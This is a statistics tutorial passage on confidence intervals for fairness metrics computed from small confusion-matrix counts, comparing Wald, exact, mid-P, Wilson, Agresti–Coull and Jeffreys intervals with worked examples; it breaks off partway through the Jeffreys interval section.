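# Confidence intervals for fairness metrics with few cases: normal, exact and resampling methods

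## Fairness metrics as estimates from counts

A confidence interval for a fairness metric is a range around the measured value that indicates how far off that value may be by chance. Group fairness metrics compare how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into yes and no, treats different groups of people. An auditor might compare the share of women and of men whom a hiring tool recommends, or the share of seriously ill patients in each racial group whom a hospital's model flags. These shares are calculated from counts, which are often tiny for small groups. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how computer arithmetic affects fairness audits, includes a comparison by race on a diabetes dataset with rates based on only 43 and 31 hospital encounters.

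*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) points out that research on fairness audits has largely overlooked their statistical side. An early and influential paper, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), explicitly ignored sampling error. It argued that with two groups, two labels and two predictions, the problem depends on only eight numbers, which samples estimate very accurately when the data are reasonably well balanced. That condition fails when one group is small or one label is rare.

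### Four cells, five rates

The true label and the prediction each take one of two values, so every case in a group falls into one of four cells. A true positive is an actual positive (for example, someone who would repay the loan) whom the classifier marks positive, and a false negative is one it marks negative. A false positive is an actual negative whom the classifier marks positive, and a true negative is one it marks negative. The counts in the four cells make up the group's confusion matrix. Here are invented counts for a larger group A and a smaller group B.

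| Cell | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 48 | 6 |
| False negatives | 12 | 4 |
| False positives | 28 | 3 |
| True negatives | 112 | 27 |
| All cases | 200 | 40 |

The prevalence, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 60/200 = 0.30 in A and 10/40 = 0.25 in B. Every other common rate also divides the count in one or two cells by a denominator, the number of cases the rate covers. The gap is the difference in a rate between the two groups, and the ratio is one group's rate divided by the other's.

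| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Group A | Group B | Gap (B − A) | Ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | true and false positives | all cases in the group | 76/200 = 0.380 | 9/40 = 0.225 | −0.155 | 0.59 |
| True positive rate | true positives | actual positives | 48/60 = 0.800 | 6/10 = 0.600 | −0.200 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | false positives | actual negatives | 28/140 = 0.200 | 3/30 = 0.100 | −0.100 | 0.50 |
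| Precision | true positives | cases predicted positive | 48/76 = 0.632 | 6/9 = 0.667 | +0.035 | 1.06 |
| Accuracy | true positives and true negatives | all cases in the group | 160/200 = 0.800 | 33/40 = 0.825 | +0.025 | 1.03 |

Three well-known fairness criteria compare the groups on these columns. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, meaning a gap of zero or a ratio of one. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so people who deserve the favourable decision should be equally likely to get it in either group. Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Taken at face value, the rates in the table violate all three criteria, while accuracy is slightly higher for B than for A.

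Group B has 40 members, but its true positive rate is calculated from only ten of them and its precision from nine. If the classifier had caught one more of those ten, B's true positive rate would be 0.70 and the gap between the groups would be half as large. Catching one more person in group A would raise A's rate only from 0.800 to 0.817.

### Sample and population

An auditor usually wants to know how the classifier treats the population these 240 people came from, such as everyone who will apply next year. That population has one fixed fairness gap, but the estimate varies because another 240 people would give a different table. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) calls a fairness gap a random variable, which is accurate for the estimate but not for the population's gap. If the classifier's true positive rate were 0.80 in both groups, equal opportunity would hold exactly, but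 chance alone would still leave group B with six or fewer hits out of ten in about 12% of audits.

Variation of this size occurs in published work. Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, collected 24 classifiers from papers in chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of between 8 and 350 cases. The 95% ranges they computed for the rates were often more than 20 percentage points wide and sometimes more than 60. Only one of the 24 was originally reported with confidence intervals. Fairness metrics vary more than overall accuracy, because accuracy uses every case, while a true positive rate gap depends on the positive cases in the smallest group. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Matters*, ran 100 different ten-fold cross-validations (a procedure that splits the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn) on a German credit dataset. The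 true positive rate gap between age groups varied more than accuracy.

Sometimes the data cover every case, such as all of a firm's applicants in one year. The rates are then exact for that year, and an interval makes sense only as a statement about the process that generated the data, which might have produced other applicants and decisions. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that analysts often leave unclear what these hypothetical alternative data are.

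### From the multinomial to the binomial

To say how much a table would vary from sample to sample, one needs a probability model for the four counts. Suppose that the cases are independent, and that each case in the group has the same probabilities of landing in the four cells, π<sub>TP</sub>, π<sub>FN</sub>, π<sub>FP</sub> and π<sub>TN</sub>, which sum to one. Any particular sequence of N cases then has a probability equal to the product of its cells' probabilities. Many sequences lead to the same table, and a factorial term counts them. The result is the multinomial distribution:

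$$P(\text{table}) = \frac{N!}{TP!\,FN!\,FP!\,TN!}\;\pi_{TP}^{TP}\,\pi_{FN}^{FN}\,\pi_{FP}^{FP}\,\pi_{TN}^{TN}$$

The cell probabilities follow from three more familiar quantities: the prevalence φ, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f. A case is a true positive if it is an actual positive and the classifier catches it, so π<sub>TP</sub> = φt. In the same way π<sub>FN</sub> = φ(1 − t), π<sub>FP</sub> = (1 − φ)f and π<sub>TN</sub> = (1 − φ)(1 − f). Write P for the number of actual positives and M for the number of actual negatives. Substituting, and multiplying top and bottom by P! and M!, splits the formula into three factors:

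$$P(\text{table}) = \binom{N}{P}\varphi^{P}(1-\varphi)^{M} \times \binom{P}{TP}t^{TP}(1-t)^{FN} \times \binom{M}{FP}f^{FP}(1-f)^{TN}$$

Each factor is a binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. The number of actual positives, P, is binomial with N trials. Given P, the true positives are binomial with P trials and success probability t, and the false positives are binomial with M trials and success probability f, independently of the true positives. Tötsch and Hoffmann build their model of the confusion matrix from these three distributions. Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Notes*, proves the general rule that fixing subtotals turns a multinomial into independent smaller multinomials, and Katsevich and Tay (2018), in *Basic Introduction to Contingency Tables*, show it for a two-by-two table.

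The other rates also become binomial proportions when cells are merged. For the selection rate, each case in the group is counted as selected or not selected, and for accuracy, each is counted as right or wrong. Precision is a binomial proportion once the number of selected cases is fixed.

An auditor can fix a denominator in advance, for example by assembling a test set with a chosen number of positives and negatives. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) models that situation with one binomial for the true positives and another for the true negatives. More often the auditor samples people, finds that ten of them are positives, and calculates as if that number had been fixed in advance. This is legitimate because, if a method's intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time for every possible denominator, they also do so at least 95% of the time on average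 when the denominator varies by chance, leaving aside samples with no positives.

The sampling design affects which rates in the test set estimate those in the population. Developers of medical tests often add extra positives to a test set because the condition is rare. The true and false positive rates still estimate the population's rates, but precision, accuracy and selection rate do not, because they depend on prevalence. Group B has a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10, so its precision in a population with 5% positives would be 0.03/0.125 = 0.24, compared with 0.667 in the table. When the designer sets the numbers of positives and negatives, the count of correct predictions is also no longer binomial, because it is the sum of two binomials with different success probabilities.

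Of the assumptions behind these intervals, independence between cases is the easiest to violate without noticing. The 43 and 31 encounters in *Same Model, Different People* came from 38 and 24 patients, so some patients were counted more than once. *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives a more extreme example from language model testing, in which ten prompt templates, each repeated 100 times with different names, do not amount to 1,000 independent cases. Treating such cases as independent tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

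### Which model a metric needs

A binomial model is enough for one rate in one group. For the gap or ratio of the same rate in two separate groups, two independent binomials are enough, because the two counts come from different people. Equalized odds requires little more. True positive rates use only the actual positives and false positive rates use only the actual negatives, so Barrainkua and colleagues treat the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates as independent. The raw cell counts are not independent, because with N fixed, a case in one cell is missing from the others, but the two rates are independent once the numbers of positives and negatives are given.

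Matters change when a metric combines rates that share a cell. Precision and the true positive rate both have the true positives on top, so a lucky extra hit raises both. Urlus, Baak and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise sampling uncertainties on the Precision-Recall curve*, derive the approximate covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov} \approx \frac{TP \cdot FP \cdot FN}{(TP+FP)^2\,(TP+FN)^2}$$

For group B this comes to 72/8,100, or a correlation of about 0.37. Treating the two rates as separate binomials would miss this correlation. The F1 score, a common summary that averages precision and the true positive rate, equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which is 12/19 = 0.63 for group B. F1 is not a binomial proportion under any fixed denominator, so its interval has to come from the joint distribution of the cells.

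The multinomial is also the natural model when the analyst prefers to treat a denominator as random. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) studies selection rate gaps for small subgroups in a sample where only the total number of people is fixed. Each person falls into one of four cells, defined by subgroup membership and decision, and the size of the subgroup varies from sample to sample.

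### Confidence, coverage and credibility

A confidence interval comes from a recipe that turns each possible dataset into a range. Its coverage is the probability, over repeated samples, that the range contains the true value. The nominal level is the coverage its users expect from it, usually 95%. With counts one can calculate the coverage exactly. Group B's true positive rate has a denominator of ten, so only eleven results are possible, from zero hits to ten, and the recipe has only eleven intervals to give. For a true rate p and a denominator n, the coverage is

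$$C(p) = \sum_{x=0}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{L(x) \le p \le U(x)\}\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$$

where L(x) and U(x) are the ends of the interval for x hits, and the indicator is one if the interval contains p and zero otherwise. In words, one adds up the probabilities of all the counts whose interval would have caught p. The sum depends on p, and nothing forces it to equal 95%. For the textbook Wald interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, it can fall far short.

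The 95% therefore describes the procedure that produces the intervals. Greenland and colleagues explain that a published interval of, say, 0.30 to 0.85 either contains the true rate or does not. They list the belief that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying within it among the common misinterpretations. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) is about this error.

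Misreading confidence intervals is very common among trained people. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed about a dozen studies of how more than 5,700 students, researchers and clinicians read them. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no real difference. Some of the researchers who ran the studies also disagreed with the standard account or made mistakes themselves. One team accepted as correct the reading that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, and another made it the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

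A 95% credible interval does have a 95% probability of containing the true rate. This is a posterior probability, which combines the data with a prior distribution, a statement of how plausible each value was beforehand. If every true positive rate from zero to one was equally plausible at the start, six hits out of ten give group B a 95% credible interval of 0.31 to 0.83. Tötsch and Hoffmann apply the same flat prior to a published test of cocaine purity, which had recognised all 26 high-purity samples and six of the eight low-purity ones. The test's true positive rate was therefore 100%, with a credible interval from 89% to almost 100%. Its true negative rate (the share of actual negatives correctly marked negative) was 75%, with a credible interval from 43% to 95%. Credible intervals depend on the choice of prior, most strongly when there are few data. Their coverage can be calculated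 with the same sum as before, but their definition does not guarantee that it reaches 95% at every true rate.

### Errors outside the interval

All of these ranges account only for chance variation in which cases were sampled, and assume that the labels, the sampling method and the metric are sound. If two of group B's four false negatives were actually negatives mislabelled as positives, B's true positive rate would be 6/8 = 0.75, and most of the gap to A would disappear. An interval computed from six out of ten does not account for such errors. If they are systematic, they do not average out in a larger sample.

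Wang warns that a confidence interval cannot correct for a filtered log or a biased sample. If a hiring audit includes only applicants who passed an earlier screening, more data will narrow the interval around the rate for those applicants, but the rate for everyone who applied may lie well outside it.

The metric may also be the wrong one. Hardt and colleagues object that a classifier can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match, and that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. In the example above, a classifier that made no mistakes would select 60 of the 200 people in group A and 10 of the 40 in group B, a selection rate gap of five percentage points. If prevalence in the two populations differs by that much, a larger audit will only estimate the same gap more precisely.

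## Why the normal approximation fails for a single rate

The Wald interval takes its name from a large-sample test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. It is the interval that most introductory courses teach, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, described its acceptance in practice as nearly universal. For x successes among n cases, the estimated rate is p̂ = x/n and the 95% interval is

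$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For group B's true positive rate, with six hits out of ten, the normal approximation gives an interval of 0.60 ± 0.30, or 0.30 to 0.90. The formula is easy to compute and always centers the interval on the estimate. It is justified by the central limit theorem, but two steps in its derivation hold only approximately in a finite sample.

### Two approximations in one formula

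Score each case 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A single score has mean p, the true rate, and variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent scores is p̂, which has mean p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), known as its standard error. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of p̂ approaches a normal curve as n grows. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so

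$$P\left(|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\right) \approx 0.95$$

The first approximation is to treat a binomial count as normally distributed. The normal curve is smooth and symmetric, but a binomial count can take only n + 1 values, and its distribution is skewed unless p is exactly 0.5.

The statement above cannot give an interval by simple arithmetic, because the standard error contains the unknown p. The second approximation replaces p with p̂. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for tests of language models, justifies this step by Slutsky's theorem. The estimated variance converges to the true one as the number of cases grows, so the limiting distribution stays the same. With 20 cases, the estimated standard error may still be far from the true one. It also shrinks as p̂ approaches zero or one.

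Together, the two steps ensure that coverage tends to 95% as n goes to infinity, for any fixed p strictly between zero and one. They give no minimum n, and no single n is large enough for every p. Brown and colleagues point out that at any fixed n, coverage falls to zero as p approaches zero or one. For instance, with 100 cases and a true rate of 0.999, about 90% of samples contain no failures, and the Wald interval covers the true rate less than 10% of the time.

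### Zero width, impossible limits and low coverage

When every case succeeds, p̂ is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, so the Wald interval runs from 1 to 1. Likewise, it runs from 0 to 0 when no case succeeds. The cocaine purity test that recognised all 26 high-purity samples would get an interval of exactly 100%, with no allowance for error. *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025) notes that samples in which every case or no case succeeds have a substantial probability when the true rate is near one or zero.

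Slightly less extreme counts give limits outside the possible range. Group B had three false positives among 30 actual negatives, and the Wald interval for its false positive rate is −0.007 to 0.207. The lower limit is negative whenever p̂ is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²), which for any denominator of 14 or more means a count of one, two or three. For the same denominators, the upper limit exceeds one when the count is one, two or three less than the denominator. Cutting the interval off at zero or one adds no coverage, because the true rate cannot lie in the part removed. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in intervals for real language models on a 20-question benchmark of tool use.

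The third failure, low coverage, cannot be seen in a single interval. Suppose a classifier's true positive rate in some group is 0.95 and the audit includes 20 actual positives. The table lists the possible results with their binomial probabilities and Wald intervals.

| Hits out of 20 | Probability | Wald interval | Contains 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.358 | 1.000 to 1.000 | no |
| 19 | 0.377 | 0.854 to 1.046 | yes |
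| 18 | 0.189 | 0.769 to 1.031 | yes |
| 17 | 0.060 | 0.694 to 1.006 | yes |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.625 to 0.975 | yes |
| 15 or fewer | 0.003 | upper limit 0.940 or less | no |

The probability of 20 hits is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.358. In those samples the interval is a single point at 1 and misses the true rate. It also misses in the 0.3% of samples with 15 hits or fewer. The probabilities in the four rows marked "yes" add up to a coverage of 0.639. The nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true rate in more than a third of such audits, nearly always because every case in the sample is a hit and the classifier looks flawless.

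Most of the lost coverage comes from the second approximation, estimating the standard error. If the auditor knew the true standard error, 0.0487, and used it in every sample, the interval for 20 hits would run from 0.904 to 1.096 and contain 0.95. The interval for 17 hits would end at 0.946 and just miss it. Coverage would then be 0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189, or about 0.925. In this example, the normal curve alone lowers coverage by about two and a half percentage points, and estimating the standard error lowers it by nearly 29 more. The score interval, one of the replacements in the next section, avoids the second loss.

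The continuity correction, a traditional fix, widens the interval by 1/(2n) on each side to allow for the gaps between possible counts. With n = 20, that is 0.025. The interval for 20 hits then starts at 0.975 and still excludes the true rate. The interval for 15 hits now reaches 0.965 and includes the true rate, which raises coverage from 0.639 to 0.641.

A true rate of 0.95 is an unfavourable case, but coverage is also low on average. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on estimating the true positive rate of document searches, puts the mean coverage of the 95% Wald interval at 85.1% for n = 20. Bowyer and colleagues simulated true rates drawn evenly from zero to one and found that average coverage was still only 92.5% at n = 100. The 99% Wald interval also falls short. Brown and colleagues calculated that its average coverage is 88.3% at n = 20, and that for every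 n up to 45 its coverage stays below 99% at every true rate.

### Why coverage jumps

Coverage goes up and down, sometimes abruptly, instead of improving steadily as the denominator grows or as the true rate moves away from 0 or 1. At n = 100, Brown and colleagues found a coverage of 0.952 for p = 0.106 but only 0.911 for p = 0.107.

The coverage sum explains the drop. With 100 cases, a count of six gives an interval that ends at 0.1065, so it contains a true rate of 0.106 but not 0.107. Between these two rates the binomial probabilities hardly change, but the coverage sum loses the entire probability of getting exactly six successes, which is a little over 4%.

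The same thing happens when p stays fixed and n grows, so adding a single case to an audit can make the interval much less reliable. For p = 0.005, which could be a classifier's false positive rate, Brown and colleagues found that coverage climbs slowly to 0.945 at n = 591 and then falls to 0.792 at n = 592. With one success, the interval's upper limit is 0.005006 at n = 591 but 0.004997 at n = 592, just below the true rate. About 15% of samples of that size have exactly one success, and their intervals now all miss the true rate. Coverage recovers to 0.948 at n = 953, then drops to 0.852 at n = 954, when the intervals from samples with two successes also miss it.

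These jumps occur because the count is discrete. Skewness, the lean of the distribution to one side, is a separate problem. The binomial is symmetric at p = 0.5, yet Brown and colleagues report coverage of 0.951 at n = 17 and 0.904 at n = 18. With 17 cases, five successes give an interval that ends at 0.511 and contains the true rate. With 18 cases, the interval for five successes ends at 0.485 and excludes it, and by symmetry the interval for 13 successes lies entirely above it. Even at n = 40, coverage is only 0.919.

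The skewness of a binomial count is (1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p)), so the skew is strongest when n is small and p is near zero or one. It makes the interval miss the true rate more often on one side than the other. At p = 0.1 and n = 30, the interval lies entirely below the true rate in 18.4% of samples, those with no successes or one, and entirely above it in 0.8%. The estimated standard error adds to the imbalance. One success in 30 gives an estimated standard error of 0.033, when the true value is 0.055, so the interval is shortest in the samples whose estimates are too low. Seven successes give 0.077, which makes the interval long enough to include the true rate.

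In their reply to the comments printed with the article, Brown and colleagues write coverage as the nominal level plus a smooth term and an oscillating one. The smooth term is a lasting bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the oscillating term shrinks only as 1/√n. Quadrupling the denominator therefore cuts the bias to about a quarter and the oscillation to about half. They regard discreteness as the main source of error in two-sided intervals, with skewness second but still important at moderately large n. For one-sided intervals, which give only an upper or a lower limit, skewness can be the larger source. These approximations assume a fixed rate and a growing denominator, so they are a poor guide to cases like 20 positives with one expected miss.

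### Rules of thumb for sample size

Because of this weakness, textbooks usually give a condition for using the formula. Brown and colleagues found six kinds of condition in 11 popular texts. The best known requires both np and n(1 − p), the expected numbers of successes and failures, to be at least 5, or at least 10 in stricter versions. Others require np(1 − p) to be at least 5 or 10, n to be at least 50 unless p is very small, or n simply to be "quite large". Another rule, taught in classrooms, requires n to be at least 30.

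Each case below satisfies at least one such rule. The coverage figures for true rates of 0.1 and one in a million come from *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021), and the rest come from Brown and colleagues.

| True rate | n | Expected successes | Rule satisfied | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 3 | n at least 30 | 0.809 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | np at least 5 | 0.879 |
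| 0.005 | 1,279 | 6.4 | np at least 5 | 0.875 |
| 0.000001 | 8,000,000 | 8 | np at least 5 | 0.892 |
| 0.107 | 100 | 10.7 | np at least 10 | 0.911 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 19.6 | np at least 10 | 0.928 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | np at least 10 | 0.919 |

A minimum on n alone is the weakest of these rules because it ignores the true rate. At p = 0.1, raising n from 20 to 30 lowers coverage from 0.876 to 0.809. Rules based on np do better because they require enough of the rarer outcome, but the row with eight million cases shows their limit. If np stays fixed while n grows and p shrinks, the binomial distribution approaches a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the Wald interval for the expected count becomes x ± 1.96√x. Coverage then depends only on the expected count, so increasing n further at the same np does not improve it.

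Brown and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the coverage that a rule can guarantee as the sample grows. When the expected count is five, the interval contains the true rate if the observed count is from 3 to 11. Their table lists the probability of this as 0.875, but their formula gives 0.870, the figure they also report later in the article. Under the rule that np must be at least 5, the worst-case coverage of a nominal 95% interval therefore stays at about 87% however large the sample is.

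For a threshold of 10, the table gives the coverage at an expected count of exactly 10, which is 0.926, but the rule also allows higher expected counts. When the expected count is just above 10.8, the interval from an observed count of six no longer reaches the true value, and coverage falls to about 0.905. Brown and colleagues report this limiting minimum elsewhere in the article.

A minimum sample size based on skewness would not solve the problem either. In a comment published with the paper by Brown and colleagues, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull note that the required n would then depend on (1 − 2p)²/(p(1 − p)). This quantity is zero at p = 0.5, so the rule would accept the 18 cases that gave a coverage of 0.904. Agresti and Coull acknowledge that the rule does not account for discreteness.

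An auditor also cannot check whether np is at least 5, because p is unknown. Many textbooks therefore use the observed rate p̂ instead, which means requiring at least five, or ten, each of observed successes and failures. Another version requires p̂ plus or minus three estimated standard errors to lie strictly between zero and one. Brown and colleagues call these rules useless because coverage is a property of the procedure over all possible samples, so a check on one sample cannot establish it.

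The Wald interval can fall short of its nominal coverage even when samples pass the stricter check of at least ten successes and ten failures. With p = 0.5 and n = 40, more than 99.9% of samples pass, yet coverage is only 0.919. If the true false positive rate is 0.1 and each group has 50 actual negatives, only about 2.5% of groups will have ten or more false positives, and their observed rates will be at least 0.20, double the true rate. An auditor who publishes intervals only for groups with at least ten false positives would in this case be selecting groups whose rates are overestimated by chance, and the Wald interval would contain the true rate in only about 62% of them.

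### Where the approximation is good enough

McGrath and Burke defend the Wald interval for rates of 0.1 and below by arguing that it fails worst when the sample is too small for any method to give a precise estimate. They measure precision by the relative margin of error, which is half the width of the interval divided by the true rate. At p = 0.1 and n = 20, the score interval has good coverage (95.7%), but its average relative margin is 1.32, so the margin is larger than the rate. They consider such an interval of little practical use and recommend a relative margin of at most 0.5. Once the sample is large enough to meet that limit, the coverage of the 95% Wald interval in their tables is between about 92% and 95.5%, and the other common intervals perform similarly.

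The recommendation translates into a count. Setting the relative margin to ε<sub>R</sub> in the Wald formula and solving for the sample size gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{\varepsilon_R^2\,p}$$

For ε<sub>R</sub> = 0.5 this comes to about 140 cases at p = 0.1, 1,500 at p = 0.01 and 15,000 at p = 0.001, with 14 or 15 expected successes at each rate. The sample size under the defence therefore gives roughly three times as many of the rarer outcome as the rule that np should be at least 5, yet coverage can still be as much as three points below 95%. McGrath and Burke find that, at p = 0.1, the Wald interval needs about 650 cases and the score interval about 350 to keep coverage between 94% and 96% at that sample size and every larger one. If coverage may range from 92% to 98%, with a looser limit on the relative margin, the numbers are about 150 and 36.

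This defence suits a researcher who can choose the sample size, which an auditor of a small group often cannot do. For a true positive rate of 0.95, the rarer outcome is a missed case, with a rate of 0.05, and the formula requires about 290 actual positives, where the worked example had 20. With only 20, an auditor can at least see from a wide interval that usually contains the true rate that the data leave the question open. The Wald interval instead shows a perfect score with no uncertainty in 36% of such samples.

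The approximation is much better for rates near 0.5. At p = 0.5 and n = 100, the coverage is 0.943, which is close enough for most purposes. In the running example, group A's selection rate of 76/200 has a Wald interval of 0.31 to 0.45, and neither skewness nor a collapse to zero width is a serious concern. Bowyer and colleagues argue against the method for small benchmarks but consider it appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. That judgement assumes that the rate's own denominator is in the thousands, not just the size of the whole dataset.

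Results from real models are also evidence against a single cut-off. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of interval on 24 medical imaging tasks, with 19 trained models for each type of task. The sample size needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen cases to several thousand, depending on the metric, the task and how results were averaged. The paper also describes a problem with measuring coverage by simulation. If a metric takes the same value in every sample drawn from a dataset, each interval shrinks to a point equal to the dataset's value, and the simulation records 100% coverage. This would happen with a classifier that made no errors on the original data, even though it might well make some on new cases.

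Even at moderate rates, the Wald interval's lower coverage does not come with greater precision. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, compared the expected lengths of five intervals and found that three of the alternatives, including the score interval, are shorter than the Wald interval except when the true rate is near zero or one. The Wald interval is shorter at those extremes largely because it has zero or nearly zero width in the samples where it misses the true rate.

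## Exact, score and Bayesian intervals for a single rate

Most replacements for the Wald interval come from inverting a test. The interval contains every possible true rate that the test does not reject, given the observed count. These methods differ in which test they invert. Bayesian intervals start from a prior instead, but their limits are often close to those of the test-based intervals.

### Inverting the binomial test

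The interval that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934 uses the binomial distribution directly. Suppose x of n cases are successes. A candidate rate is too low if it makes x or more successes very unlikely, and too high if it makes x or fewer very unlikely. A 95% interval allows 2.5% for each tail, so its limits p<sub>L</sub> and p<sub>U</sub> solve

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

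The Clopper–Pearson interval has a lower limit of 0 when x = 0 and an upper limit of 1 when x = n. Group B had six hits out of ten, which gives an interval of 0.262 to 0.878 for its true positive rate. The chance of six or more hits is 2.5% if the true rate is 0.262, and the chance of six or fewer is 2.5% if it is 0.878.

Software finds these limits from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from zero to one with two shape parameters. A binomial tail probability equals an area under a beta density. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, then

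$$p_L = B(0.025;\ x,\ n-x+1), \qquad p_U = B(0.975;\ x+1,\ n-x)$$

If there are no successes in n trials, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025<sup>1/n</sup>, and if all n are successes, the lower limit is 0.025<sup>1/n</sup>.

The guarantee holds because the interval misses the true rate only if the count falls in an upper or lower tail, each with a probability of at most 2.5%. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 5%, whatever the true rate and the denominator.

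The probabilities of an exact 95% interval missing the true rate on either side usually add up to less than 5%, because counts are whole numbers. In the earlier example, with a true rate of 0.95 and 20 actual positives, the probability of 16 or fewer hits is 1.6% and that of 17 or fewer is 7.5%. Each side is allowed at most 2.5%, so a low count makes the interval miss the true rate only at 16 or fewer hits. A high count never does, because even 20 hits out of 20 has a probability of 36%. Coverage is therefore 98.4%. With 20 cases, the interval can miss on only one side whenever the true rate is above 0.832 or below 0.168, so its coverage there is at least 97.5%.

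Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, averaged the coverage of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval over all true rates from zero to one and found 99.0% with 5 cases, 97.3% with 30 and 96.5% with 100. This extra coverage comes with a wider interval. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, showed that the Clopper–Pearson interval is on average longer than the Jeffreys interval, described below, by about 1/n, or 0.05 with 20 cases. This difference hardly depends on the true rate or the nominal level. An expected length of 0.05 requires about 40 more cases with Clopper–Pearson than with Jeffreys.

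The mid-P interval reduces the excess by counting only half the probability of the observed count in each tail:

$$\tfrac12 P(X = x \mid p_L) + P(X > x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad \tfrac12 P(X = x \mid p_U) + P(X < x \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

The tails are now smaller, so the test rejects more candidate rates, and the interval becomes shorter but loses its coverage guarantee. Agresti and Coull found average coverage of 95.8% with 30 cases, and say coverage is never much below the nominal level. They consider the interval a reasonable choice, especially when the true rate may be very close to zero or one.

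### The Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals

Edwin B. Wilson's interval of 1927, the score interval for one rate, keeps the normal approximation but does not estimate the standard error. It contains every candidate p that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

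The midpoint of the Wilson interval is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half. With 20 cases, the observed rate has a weight of 0.84. The term z²/4 under the root keeps the interval from shrinking to a point, and the limits always stay between zero and one. Despite its better coverage, the Wilson interval is shorter than the Wald interval whenever the observed rate lies between 0.15 and 0.85, as Agresti and Coull showed. For group B's six out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 0.31 to 0.83 and the Wald interval from 0.30 to 0.90.

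The Wilson interval's average coverage is between 95% and 95.5% at every sample size that Agresti and Coull tabulated, from 5 to 100. But coverage is much lower in two narrow ranges of true rates, one near 0 and one near 1. With one error in 20 cases, the interval for the error rate starts at 0.0089. A true error rate just below 0.0089 is therefore inside the interval only if the sample contains no errors, which has a probability of 83.7%. As the sample size grows, the dip near 0 moves closer to 0 but does not disappear, and its lowest point tends to 83.8%.

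Agresti and Coull suggest reducing the lower limit after a single error to 0.051/n, or 0.0026 with 20 cases, which raises the worst coverage in large samples to 89.5%. Brown and colleagues make the same change and also reduce the lower limit after two errors to 0.355/n. Both constants come from the Poisson distribution.

The Agresti–Coull interval is a simplification for teaching. Its authors noticed that z² is nearly 4, so the Wilson midpoint is close to (x + 2)/(n + 4). Their advice was to add two successes and two failures to the data and then apply the Wald formula. The general version adds z²/2 of each:

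$$\tilde p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{n+z^2}}, \qquad \tilde p = \frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}$$

The Agresti–Coull interval always contains the Wilson interval, and its extra width raises coverage where Wilson's dips, at true rates near zero and one. For the version that adds two successes and two failures, the lowest coverage at any true rate is 91.7% with 10 cases and at least 92% with more. The limits can still fall below zero or above one. In their later comment on Brown and colleagues, Agresti and Coull said they preferred Wilson's interval for statistical practice and their own for elementary courses.

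### The Jeffreys interval

A beta prior makes the Bayesian calculation simple. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the posterior after x successes in n cases is Beta(x + a, n − x + b), so the prior acts like a extra successes and b extra failures. The flat prior used in the previous examples is Beta(1, 1). The Jeffreys prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, is Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near zero and one. Its 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end:

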